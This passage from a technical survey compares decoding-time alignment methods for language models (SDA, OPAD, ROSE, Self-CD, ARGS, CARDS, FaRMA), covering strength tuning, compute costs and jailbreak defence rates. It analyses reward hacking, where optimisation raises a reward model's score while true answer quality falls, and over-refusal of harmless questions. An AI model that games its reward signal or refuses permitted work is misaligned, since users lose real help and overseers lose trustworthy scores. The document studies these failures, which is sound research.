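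Xia and Deng conclude that both parts contribute, but the main results for the same model make this less clear. Averaged over the two helpfulness tests, full SDA beat the base model by 57.8%, practically the same as the version without the temperature rule. The rule may still improve many answers that had already beaten the base model, because a win rate doesn't measure how much better each answer is. On harmlessness, full SDA lost the direct comparison with the version without the rule but did better than that version against the base model, at 9.4%, though both differences are small.

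The grade is the most distinctive part of the method and the reason for the extra answer. But no experiment fixes $a$ at one value for all questions, so there is no evidence that setting the strength by the grade works better than keeping it constant.

The tests of $k$ and of the temperature setting used only the first 100 questions from each dataset, so the standard error of a win rate can reach ten points. Harmlessness varied between −8% and 7% with no clear pattern. Honesty changed more, falling from 40% at $k=2$ to 1% at $k=4$. The main experiments used the settings that did best in these tests and included the same questions.

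### OPAD: the same contrast at a fixed strength

A close relative of SDA provides the missing comparison with a plain prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, call their method OPAD and the instruction a principle, $c$. They choose each token $y_t$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,c)\;e^{\,r/\beta},\qquad r=\sum_{t'=t-1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{t'}\mid x,c)}{\pi(y_{t'}\mid x)}$$

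Here $\pi$ is the base model, $x$ is the question, and every probability also depends on the answer so far. For the current token, this is SDA's formula with $1/\beta$ in place of $k\,a$. OPAD needs no first answer or grader, and it uses the same strength for every question in a task, which is 1 for general helpfulness and summaries and 0.5 for role-playing.

The sum also includes a term for the previous token, which should make no difference. That token is already fixed when the model chooses the next one, so its term is the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Yet adding the term improved results against the plain principle from 30.3% wins and 22.3% losses to 35.8% wins and 23.5% losses on Vicuna 7B, and by slightly more on Mistral 7B. Either the code differs from the formula, for example by adding each candidate's log-ratio from one step earlier, or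 the gain is partly due to chance in a test with 400 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues justify the contrast by arguing that moving away from the uninstructed model brings the text closer to what people want, provided that the uninstructed model matches people's preferences poorly and the principle is a good one. Moving away from a bad answer does not guarantee a good one, but the first condition implies that OPAD should help least where the base model is already well trained, and the results fit that prediction. Each row of the table compares OPAD with the same model given the principle in its prompt, and a language model judges the answers.

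| Model and task | OPAD wins | OPAD loses |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, helpful and harmless dialogue | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| Vicuna 7B, summaries | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna 7B, playing a role | 56.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, helpful and harmless dialogue | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, playing a role | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The contrast clearly adds to the effect of the prompt when the model has to talk like a poet or a talk-show host, a style it would not adopt by default. On general dialogue with the newer Llama model, it adds almost nothing, and the win rate by SDA's measure would be 3%. The dialogue judge's criteria again closely follow the principle, although here both sides receive it.

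OPAD also loses to some methods that need more computation. On Vicuna 7B dialogue, picking the best of 16 answers with a reward model beat it 36.3% to 25.3%. When its strength was raised to 2 in the role-playing test, OPAD lost 48.8% of comparisons and won 39.0%. SDA comes close to a strength of 2 whenever the first answer gets a very low grade.

### Choosing what to contrast with

SDA and OPAD both subtract the model's prediction without an instruction. ROSE subtracts its prediction under a harmful one:

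$$z_{\text{safe}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{harmful}}$$

The two terms are the logits under a safe and a harmful system prompt. This looks different from SDA's formula, but it can be rewritten as

$$(1-\alpha)\left[z_{\text{safe}}+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(z_{\text{safe}}-z_{\text{harmful}})\right]$$

The factor in front only changes the temperature, which doesn't affect the greedy search that ROSE uses. For open-ended answers, Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$, which corresponds to a strength of 1. The strength grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=1$, only the difference between the prompts remains, and the model's ordinary preference for sensible words is gone. That would explain why performance dropped at $\alpha=1.1$.

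The baseline already had the safe system prompt, so the gains come from the contrast itself. Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with little safety training, gained the most, at almost 14 points in safety score. Qwen-chat 7B, which had been trained on human preferences, improved only from 89.19% to 89.25% accuracy on a Chinese test of values.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the prompt to subtract, using Alpaca 7B and two safety tests with fixed answers. Ordinary decoding averaged 61.8%. Subtracting the prediction under a harmful prompt raised this to 63.6%, while subtracting the prediction with no system prompt, the choice closest to SDA's, lowered it to 60.0%. A prompt of random words reached 62.6%, so, as with self-debiasing, some of the benefit does not depend on what the second prompt means. The differences are small and the model is old, but the results suggest that removing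 the system prompt is a poor way to approximate bad behaviour.

### The same contrast in reverse

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, used the contrast to make models refuse less. Their example is "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks about stopping a computer program but contains the alarming word "kill". They found that a system prompt stressing safety made models attend more to such words. It also made standard refusals more likely on harmless questions, lowering the refusals' perplexity for Llama 2 7B from 83.0 to 21.9.

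Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), therefore removes some of the prompt's effect:

$$\text{softmax}\big(y-\alpha\,(y-y')\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's output with the safety prompt and $y'$ is its output without it. Self-CD subtracts the difference, whereas SDA adds it. Shi and colleagues report that subtracting it reduced refusals of harmless questions by an average of 20%, with almost no effect on safety.

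If a safety instruction makes the model more likely to refuse harmless questions, amplifying the instruction with SDA should make it refuse even more of them. Xia and Deng tested harmlessness only on harmful questions, so their results don't measure how often SDA refuses harmless ones.

Dang and colleagues later tested the two older methods, ROSE and Self-CD, against seven jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROSE raised the average share of attacks resisted from 38% without a defence to 80%, but also raised false refusals from 5.6% to 9.5%. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised resistance only from 41% to 45%. Self-CD raised resistance on Llama to 55% and slightly increased false refusals, which Shi and colleagues had designed it to reduce. Dang and colleagues may have reversed the sign to turn it into a defence, as Zhu and colleagues did when they used Self-CD as a baseline for OPAD.

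*Persona-judge* (2025) uses two prompts without subtracting anything. The model proposes tokens under a prompt that describes one preference, then accepts or rejects them under a prompt that describes another. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding drafts and checks tokens in a similar way, but uses two models. Like the other contrastive methods, *Persona-judge* can only draw on preferences that the base model can already follow.

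## How strong the correction can be before quality falls

Most of these methods have a strength setting, and raising it far enough makes the answers worse, as happened with OPAD and SDA. How far a developer can safely raise it depends on two kinds of failure.

### Over-steering and reward hacking

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes over-steering from reward hacking. Over-steering pushes the text so far from what the base model would write that the text degenerates and even the alignment score drops. In reward hacking, the score keeps rising while an independent judge rates the answers lower. A developer who watches only the score will notice over-steering but mistake reward hacking for better answers.

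In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked Zephyr 7B, a chat model, how to make a fake credit card while varying the strength of its preference training. At strength 0 the model gave instructions, and at strength 1 it advised against the idea. At strength 10 it still objected, but its words ran together and the text lost coherence. In another test, they rewarded a small summarising model only for the length of its summaries. As the strength increased, the reward rose but the summaries got worse. A model can earn the full reward by copying the article and stopping at the right length.

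Reward models trained on human preferences have less obvious flaws, but their top choices are still unreliable, and a strong correction pushes the output toward those choices. Wang and colleagues used different reward models to rank ten Qwen3 answers to each of 300 prompts. The rankings from two of them, UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, differed on 40.3% of answer pairs and had the same top answer for only 19.7% of prompts. Random picks would match 10% of the time.

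### ARGS on Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues looked for reward hacking during decoding by running ARGS on Qwen3-8B with greedy search. ARGS adds a reward to each candidate token's log-probability. The model answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF at correction strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with answers Qwen3-8B wrote without correction.

At strength 0.5 there was no sign of reward hacking. As the strength rose, the average reward kept climbing, but GPT-4 came to prefer the uncorrected answer to the ARGS answer in more than 60% of comparisons. With 300 prompts the standard error is about three points, so chance cannot explain the result.

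These strengths depend on this reward model's scale, so they don't transfer to other reward models. Wang and colleagues also add an end marker to every candidate before scoring it, so the reward model scores each unfinished answer as if it were complete. This may favour tokens that are good stopping points over tokens that lead to a useful continuation.

### Capping the reward

They tested a fix that capped each token's reward at either 5 or 2. Suppose a sensible token has a log-probability of −0.2 and a reward of 3, while an odd one has −5 and 6. At strength 2, their totals are 5.8 and 7, so ARGS picks the odd token. Capping rewards at 5 lowers the odd token's total to 5, so ARGS picks the sensible one.

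Capping the reward at either 2 or 5 lowered the average reward and raised the win-or-tie rate at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, hacking did not appear at any strength tested. In theory, caps help by limiting the correction. If all scores lie between 0 and $B$, a correction of strength $\lambda$ can change a token's probability by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda B}$ in either direction. At strength 2, that is about 55 for a cap of 2 and 22,000 for a cap of 5. But the experiment capped rewards only from above, so a very low reward could still suppress a token without limit.

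The tighter cap may also work partly by stopping ARGS from correcting some tokens. In the main experiment on the same model and dataset, the uncorrected answers had an average reward of 2.76. If the capped runs used the same reward model, all the candidates would often have exceeded 2 late in a good answer. The cap would then have made their rewards equal, leaving the choice to the base model.

A cap can also remove useful distinctions between good answers. On SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit posts, Qwen3-8B averaged a reward of 2.95 without correction. Controlled Decoding, the prefix-scorer method of Mudgal and colleagues, raised the average to 3.10 without a cap but only to 2.96 with one. ARGS barely changed, averaging 3.26 without a cap and 3.29 with one.

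Wang and colleagues therefore propose a smooth threshold instead of a plain cap. Candidates well above it get almost the full reward $B$, and those well below get almost none. The system calculates a new threshold for each set of candidates, aiming for the average reward the corrected model would reach. With Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, this raised the average reward of ARGS from 3.23 to 3.33. GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those of plain ARGS in 66.7% of comparisons.

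If the prefix scorer is poor, the correction may not help at any strength. With Llama3-8B-Instruct and one reward model, Controlled Decoding lowered reward even at small strengths. With another reward model, it raised reward by at most 0.06, and doubling the scorer's training data did not help.

### When a higher score must mean a worse answer

Reward hacking can arise from a single misjudged answer. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write each of three answers. A reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0, 3 and 1.

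| Strength | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.01 |

A little correction improves average quality because it removes the worst answer. Beyond a strength of 0.6, further correction mostly moves probability from the second answer to the third, which has a higher score but lower quality. In general, average quality rises with strength as long as the covariance between quality and score is positive among the corrected model's answers, and it peaks where that covariance reaches zero.

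Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this peak the hacking threshold. They study methods that sample several complete answers and select one by its score, such as best-of-$n$, which picks the highest-scoring one. They describe each answer by its score percentile $u$ among the base model's answers, and treat true quality as a function of $u$. They prove that if quality is bounded and a higher setting always shifts probability towards higher percentiles, then as the setting increases, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once.

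Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the late decline occurs only if quality falls as the score approaches its maximum, so that the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them. If quality rises with the score everywhere, stronger selection never lowers quality.

The theorem is also too general as stated. Suppose quality is $u-u^{10}+u^{1000}$, which climbs to 0.70, drops to 0.05 and jumps to 1 at the very top. This meets the theorem's conditions, and the average quality of best-of-$n$ is then

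$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+10}+\frac{n}{n+1000}$$

The value is 0.41 for a single answer, 0.52 for $n=3$, 0.17 for $n=100$ and 0.91 for $n=10{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength. The conclusion does hold for best-of-$n$ if the quality curve has a single peak.

In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading for only the top 5% of answers, which was enough to make true reward decline. Among 50 random candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from that top 5%, in which case the selected answer does too. With about 50 or more candidates, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen strength gave about 10% more true reward than taking the highest-scoring answer.

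*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also proves that best-of-$n$ gets worse once $n$ passes a critical value. The quality that any selection method can guarantee depends on the reward model's error and on how often the base model writes good answers. If the ideal answer has a probability of 1% under the base model and the reward model's typical error is 0.1, every method falls at least 0.25 short of the ideal in the worst case. The paper proposes a more cautious method that weights answers in proportion to their reward above a cut-off instead of exponentially, and proves that extra samples do not make this method worse.

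The safe strength of the correction also varies between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate how the highest scores are distributed among each prompt's candidate answers. They select aggressively where very high scores are rare, and cautiously where many answers score near the maximum and errors in those scores could dominate the choice.

### The largest gain a score allows

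Even a perfect score can buy only so much improvement for a given departure from the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate that limit exactly. Write $p$ for the base model's distribution over complete answers and $p'$ for the corrected one, with $p'\propto p\,e^{\lambda r}$. The gain in average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\Big)$$

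The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Since $\log(p'/p)=\lambda r-\log Z$, the first divergence is $\lambda\mathbb{E}_{p'}[r]-\log Z$ and the second is $\log Z-\lambda\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]$. Adding them cancels $\log Z$. The formula gives a limit because no other distribution with the same $\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$ has a higher average reward.

A developer can estimate this limit before correcting anything, because the gain also equals the covariance between $r$ and $e^{\lambda r}/\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda r}]$ under the base model. Fewer than 1,000 sampled answers per prompt were usually enough for the estimate, although high strengths need more. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-$n$ came close to the limit, but needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to do so at high strengths. Three common retraining methods fell well short of the limit.

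A stronger correction amplifies the reward model's errors more. If the reward model scores an answer 1 point too high, the correction overweights that answer by a factor of 2.7 at strength 1 and 148 at strength 5, relative to answers it scores correctly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models removes their independent errors but not the errors they share.

### From whole answers to single tokens

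These theorems all concern complete answers, and only some of the results also hold for corrections of single tokens. The formula for the gain still holds if each token has a fixed score. In the example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", a correction of strength 2 raised the expected score by 1.28. The formula gives the same value, which is half the sum of the two divergences, 1.04 and 1.53.

But the limit for one token is a poor guide to the limit for a whole answer, because the departures accumulate. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the fact that the KL divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. In the example, a correction of strength 1 produced a divergence of 0.42 at one token, so twenty such corrections would add up to 8.4. Picking the best of 10,000 complete answers produces a divergence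 of about 8.2, so a correction that looks moderate at each token can be extreme for the whole answer.

Entesari and colleagues adjust the model's internal state just before it computes the logits. They directly limit how far this shifts the output probabilities from the original model's by subtracting a penalty based on an estimate of the divergence. The estimate is accurate only for small adjustments, so it is least reliable when they become large enough to over-steer the model.

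The theory of reward hacking carries over less well. The covariance rule would hold at a single step if every candidate token had a fixed true quality. But a token's quality depends on the text that follows, and a stronger correction also changes that text. No theorem here guarantees a single peak for ARGS or similar methods. The Qwen3-8B experiment shows that these methods can hack a reward model, but not that all of them must.

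### Interpolating between two models

Decoding-time Realignment lets a developer try different strengths without retraining. It needs a model before and after preference training, and mixes their logits at every token:

$$z=z_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

A strength of 0 gives the earlier model and 1 gives the trained one. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 move further in the same direction. This method applies the general correction using the log-ratio that Alignment-Aware Decoding uses as its score.

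When applied to the probabilities of complete answers, the mixture exactly matches the result of ideal training with a different KL penalty. Ideal training with a penalty of $\beta$ multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Raising that factor to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the factor for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$.

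Mixing is only an approximation when applied token by token. In the earlier example, token A always leads to a reward of 0, and token B leads to +2 or −2 with equal chance. Ideal training with $\beta=1$ adds 1.33 to the logit of B. Mixing at strength 2 doubles this to 2.65, but the exact addition would be 3.31. At strength 0.5, mixing adds 0.66, but the exact addition would be 0.43.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries, with strengths from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2, a Google model, compared the results on 1,000 posts. At some strengths above 1, the mixture beat the trained model, which suggests that the original training had changed the model too little. Models retrained with the corresponding penalties performed much like the mixtures. A developer can therefore use mixing to find a good strength and then retrain once, instead of running two models for every answer.

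The range of usable strengths can be narrow. Liu and colleagues used the method to make PaLM 2 rewrite a list of arguments without adding anything. At a very low strength, the model invented claims, while at strength 2 it wrote a faithful text. At strength 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

### Tuning on a validation set

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the hacking threshold directly from a set of answers scored by both the reward model and a more trustworthy judge. It converts the reward model's scores to percentiles, then solves for the setting at which the judge's average rating stops rising. For the softer version of best-of-$n$, which picks one of $n$ answers at random with weight $e^{\lambda u}$ for an answer at percentile $u$, the judge's rating and the percentile have zero covariance at this setting.

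Calibration happens only once, so it can use a trusted judge that is too slow or expensive for everyday use. In the test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, HedgeTune located the thresholds. In a more realistic test, small reward models learned from the preferences of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Khalaf and colleagues found the peak in this test, where one existed, by an ordinary search over settings. Where the small model always disagreed with the larger one, applying no correction worked best. The larger model stood in for true quality, so the test could not detect errors that both models share. If average quality changes direction more than once as the correction gets stronger, as in the counterexample above, HedgeTune could also stop at a lesser peak or even at a low point.

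HedgeTune applies only to selection among complete answers. For token-level methods, a developer can generate answers at several strengths and have a separate judge compare them. Wang and colleagues chose the strength for their main ARGS experiments this way, taking the best value before reward hacking or over-steering began.

### Fixing a limit on harm

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, starts from a limit on harm instead of a strength. It uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, and combines them into one score:

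$$r_\mu=r-\mu\,c$$

The developer chooses the highest acceptable average cost $\tau$, and LARA solves for the weight $\mu$ by binary search, which works because average cost never rises as $\mu$ grows. The search raises $\mu$ when the cost is above $\tau$ and lowers it when the cost is below.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to answer a dangerous question with full instructions ($r=2$, $c=2$), a harmless overview ($r=1$, $c=0$) or a refusal ($r=0$, $c=-1$). The guidance strength is 1 and the limit is $\tau=0$. At a given $\mu$, the three answers have weights $e^{2-2\mu}$, $e$ and $e^{\mu}$, and each answer's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three.

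| $\mu$ | Instructions | Overview | Refusal | Average cost | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Without the cost term, the average cost is too high. The search then tries $\mu=1$, which is stricter than necessary, then 0.5 and 0.75, which are too lenient, and converges to about 0.90. A hand calculation confirms this result, since the cost here is zero when $2e^{2-2\mu}=e^{\mu}$, which gives $\mu=(2+\log 2)/3\approx0.90$.

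The solution still gives full instructions 19% of the time. The limit applies to the average, so frequent refusals can offset an occasional very harmful answer. LARA sets only the weight of harm against helpfulness. The developer still has to choose the overall guidance strength, and a bad choice can cause over-steering.

In practice, LARA estimates the averages from several sampled answers to each prompt in a small set. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges, but the guarantee is too loose to use. Even if rewards, costs and $\mu$ never exceed 1 and the guidance strength is 1, bringing one of its error terms down to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt.

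The experiments are more encouraging. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a weight of $\mu=0.6$. With best-of-$n$, smaller weights broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For token-level methods, the weight is only a heuristic, and ARGS and PARGS still had low helpfulness with it.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-$n$ answers barely changed with $\mu$. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that it rated both qualities from one general impression, which would hide any trade-off between them. The changes in the answers may also have been too small to matter to a reader.

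## What the correction costs per token

A correction can leave the answers intact and still be too slow to use, because the system has to do extra work on top of the base model's usual forward pass. The time ratio is the average time per generated token with the method, divided by the time without it. A rough estimate is

$$R\approx 1+f\,c+\frac{D}{T}$$

Here $f$ is the share of tokens that the system corrects, and $c$ is the extra work per corrected token, measured in base-model passes. $D$ is any one-off work, such as generating a first answer or a risk rating, in the same unit, and $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens. A risk rating that takes as long as generating 20 tokens adds 0.1 to the ratio for a 200-token answer and 0.01 for a 2,000-token answer.

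The table applies this to the six main methods for a 200-token answer. It assumes that the passes run one after another and that reward models and experts are as large as the base model. It excludes the time needed to process the prompt.

| Method | Tokens corrected | Extra passes for each | Extra model | Extra memory | One-off cost | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing, six attributes | All | 6 | None | Six caches | Processing the lead-ins | 7 |
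| RAIN | All | Depends on the search | Small similarity network | Caches for the branches | None | No fixed value |
| ARGS, ten candidates | All | 10 | Reward model | Its weights and cache | Prompt through the reward model | 11 |
| SafeDecoding | First 2 | 1 | Fine-tuned expert | Added weights and one cache | Prompt through the expert | 1.01 |
| Alignment-Enhanced Decoding (AED) | First 30 | 1 | None | Cache for up to 30 tokens | None per answer | 1.15 |
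| SDA | All | 1 | GPT-4.1 as outside grader | One cache | First answer and its grade | 3, plus grading |

With long prompts, the caches can take more memory than an extra model. Self-debiasing puts each lead-in before the prompt, which changes every stored vector after it, so its seven texts cannot share a cache. For a 128K-token prompt on a 70B model, each cache would take about 40 GiB, or about 280 GiB in total. AED leaves the prompt out of its second reading, so its extra cache stays tiny.

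### Estimates and measurements

Liu and colleagues measured a time ratio of 1.04 for AED on both Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. With 30 corrected tokens, the estimate gives 1.04 only if the answers average 750 tokens. For 200-token answers, the second reading would have to take about a quarter as long as a normal pass, which is possible if the system processes both readings in one batch. The test, which used ten jailbreaks and ten harmless prompts, was also too coarse to measure a 4% slowdown. It gave ratios of 0.87 and 0.88 for a perplexity filter, which only adds a check and cannot make the model itself faster.

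For SafeDecoding, Wang and colleagues measured ratios of 1.07 on Vicuna, 1.03 on Llama 2 7B and 1.02 on Llama 2 13B, in line with the 3% to 7% overhead in the original paper. Two extra passes would fully explain the 1.07 only if answers were about 29 tokens long. The rest of the overhead probably comes from running the prompt through the expert.

ARGS is much slower. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, timed it with ten candidates and a reward model as large as the base model. ARGS took 32 minutes to write a set of summaries and 26 minutes on a dialogue task, while the base model took 2 minutes on each. The ratios, 16 and 13, are somewhat above the estimate of 11, but the published times are in whole minutes, so each base time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes.

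RAIN's time per token depends on how long it searches, so the formula can't predict the slowdown and can only be used to infer the extra time from a measured ratio. The published ratio of about 4 means that, for every token RAIN keeps, discarded drafts and self-evaluations take as long as three base passes.

ALIGNBEAM, which mixes in the probabilities of a safe model with a different vocabulary, writes three complete drafts, so it should take a little over three times as long as the base model. Chawla and colleagues measured about five times for Llama 3.1 8B, at 16.9 seconds per answer instead of 3.3. About 30% of the time went into extending the drafts with mixed probabilities, although this stage writes only 15 tokens in total. If the answers reached the 150-token limit, each mixed step took about as long as 15 ordinary tokens, which is more than one extra pass of a 3-billion-parameter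 model can explain. The system also translates 50 tokens through text at every step, and it may reprocess the whole prompt each time, since the paper mentions reusing the key-value cache only for the final stage.

ALIGNBEAM's default setting reportedly takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, but both ends of that range seem to come from the same model. DeepSeek-Math took 25.8 seconds instead of 5.6, which is a ratio of 4.6, but the paper lists it as 6.61. A faster mode, with one draft, three mixed steps and no judge, takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

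### Why the ratios do not form a ranking

Some papers measure time per token and others time per answer, and the results can differ greatly when a correction makes the model refuse, because refusals are short. Suppose a base model takes 20 milliseconds per token and writes a harmful 500-token answer in 10 seconds. A correction adds 140 milliseconds per answer, 100 to process the prompt and 40 for two extra passes, and the model now refuses in 50 tokens, taking 1.14 seconds. The corrected model takes 0.11 times as long per answer, so it appears about nine times faster, but it takes 1.14 times as long per token. On a harmless question with a 500-token answer, the same correction has a time ratio of 1.01 by either measure.

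AED has the same problem on a larger scale, because 30 corrected tokens are 60% of a 50-token refusal but only 4% of a 750-token answer. The mix of prompts can therefore change the result more than the choice of method.

Chawla and colleagues compared several defences by time per answer. Starting every answer with a fixed refusal took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as ordinary decoding, although it needs no second model and no extra passes. Longer answers or delays in the test software may have caused the slowdown. LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks unsafe prompts or answers, took 3.9 to 6.0 times as long, but they ran it in the same three-draft setup as ALIGNBEAM. That setup partly explains why they concluded that ALIGNBEAM is about as fast as other defences.

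The added time per token also depends on hardware and batch size. When a GPU generates a single answer, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. It can use each read for several texts at once, so a second text in the same batch adds little time. If the GPU is already busy with many answers, the second text adds almost as much time as the first. A helper model's size is an imperfect guide to its speed, because some delays in each pass do not shrink with the model.

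### CARDS: score segments instead of tokens

One way to reduce the cost of ARGS is to use the reward model less often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, introduced CARDS, which does the following:

1. The base model samples tokens until the entropy of its next-token probabilities reaches a threshold, or until the segment reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.
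2. The reward model scores the whole text so far, including the new segment.
3. The system accepts the segment with a probability that depends on its reward $r$ and a target $\tau$:

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}\right)$$

4. If it rejects the segment, the base model samples another from the same point.

The target rises as the answer gets longer. With the default $\beta=0.7$, the system always accepts a segment that meets the target, accepts one that scores 0.7 below it 37% of the time, and accepts one that scores 2.1 below it 5% of the time.

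A language model's next-token entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and higher where the next one starts. A point of high entropy is therefore a natural place to end a segment, where the text so far is more like the complete answers the reward model was trained on. In Li and colleagues' tests, the reward model ranked segments that ended at these points more accurately than segments of fixed length.

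The table gives results for HH-RLHF, with answers of up to 128 tokens. ARGS scored 40 candidates per token, and best-of-20 generated 20 complete answers.

| Base model and method | Base-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |
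| Mistral 7B, ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 244.3 |
| Mistral 7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 236.7 |
| Mistral 7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48.4 |

Li and colleagues report that CARDS cuts decoding time by about 70% compared with other slow methods, not with the plain base model. On LLaMA 7B, CARDS made 873 passes for a 128-token answer, or almost seven per token. On Mistral, it made 4.5 per token. When Rashid and colleagues tested CARDS on smaller models, it took 8.5 and 10 times as long as ordinary sampling.

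The table also shows that the number of passes alone does not predict how long a method takes. ARGS made twice as many passes as best-of-20 but took about the same time, probably because it can process all the candidates for one token as a batch.

CARDS searches efficiently for answers that the reward model scores highly, but it was a weak defence on AdvBench, where it reduced LLaMA 7B's attack success rate only from 100% to 93%. Its answers may also lack variety. Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each dialogue prompt and used ROUGE-L, which is 1 for identical texts, to measure how much the answers overlapped. The average was 0.86 for CARDS and 0.29 for the base model.

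### FaRMA: score every candidate in one pass

Rashid and colleagues built a reward model, FaRMA, that scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, as GenARM's reward model does. FaRMA's scores can take any value, whereas GenARM's must be log-probabilities. At each step, the system adds a multiple of the scores to the base model's log-probabilities and samples from the $k$ tokens with the highest totals. Because one pass scores every token, increasing $k$ does not require more passes, whereas in ARGS it does.

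Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of complete answers. The other applies to prefixes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[V(y_{1:i})-\max_{y_{i+1}}V(y_{1:i+1})\right]^2$$

$V$ is the score that FaRMA gives to a text. The loss is zero when a prefix has the same score as its best one-token extension. If this holds at every step, a prefix's score equals the reward of the best complete answer that could follow it. FaRMA can find the best one-token extension in one pass, whereas an ordinary reward model would need a pass for every token in the vocabulary.

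Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference with two openings. The base model completes opening A into an answer with a reward of 6 or −6, with equal probability, and always completes opening B into an answer with a reward of 4. A prefix scorer trained on average rewards, as in Controlled Decoding, scores A at 0 and B at 4, so it ranks B higher. FaRMA ranks A higher because it scores A at 6 and B at 4.

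They consider A the right choice, but whether it is depends on the guidance strength. At strength 1, the exact whole-answer correction, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$, adds 5.3 to the logit of A and 4 to that of B. At strength 0.1, it adds 0.17 and 0.40, so B comes out ahead. Taking the maximum matches the exact solution only when the guidance is very strong. Like GenARM, taking the maximum can also favour an opening because of one excellent but very improbable answer.

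The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B for summaries and Pythia 2.8B for dialogue. A separate reward model for complete answers calculated the average rewards.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes | Reward, dialogue | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA, same size as base model | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
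| FaRMA, half the size | | | 1.41 | 3 |
| DPO (retrained model) | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |

FaRMA's time ratios are about 2.5 for the full-size model and 1.5 for the smaller one, close to the estimates of 2 and 1.5. FaRMA is clearly faster than ARGS, but the rewards have standard errors of 0.12 to 0.19, which are too large to distinguish FaRMA from CARDS on either task. DPO scored about as well as FaRMA without slowing generation.

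Total times also depend on answer length. In the dialogue test, FaRMA generated 90 tokens per answer and ARGS generated 72, so FaRMA was about 5 times faster per answer but 6.5 times faster per token.

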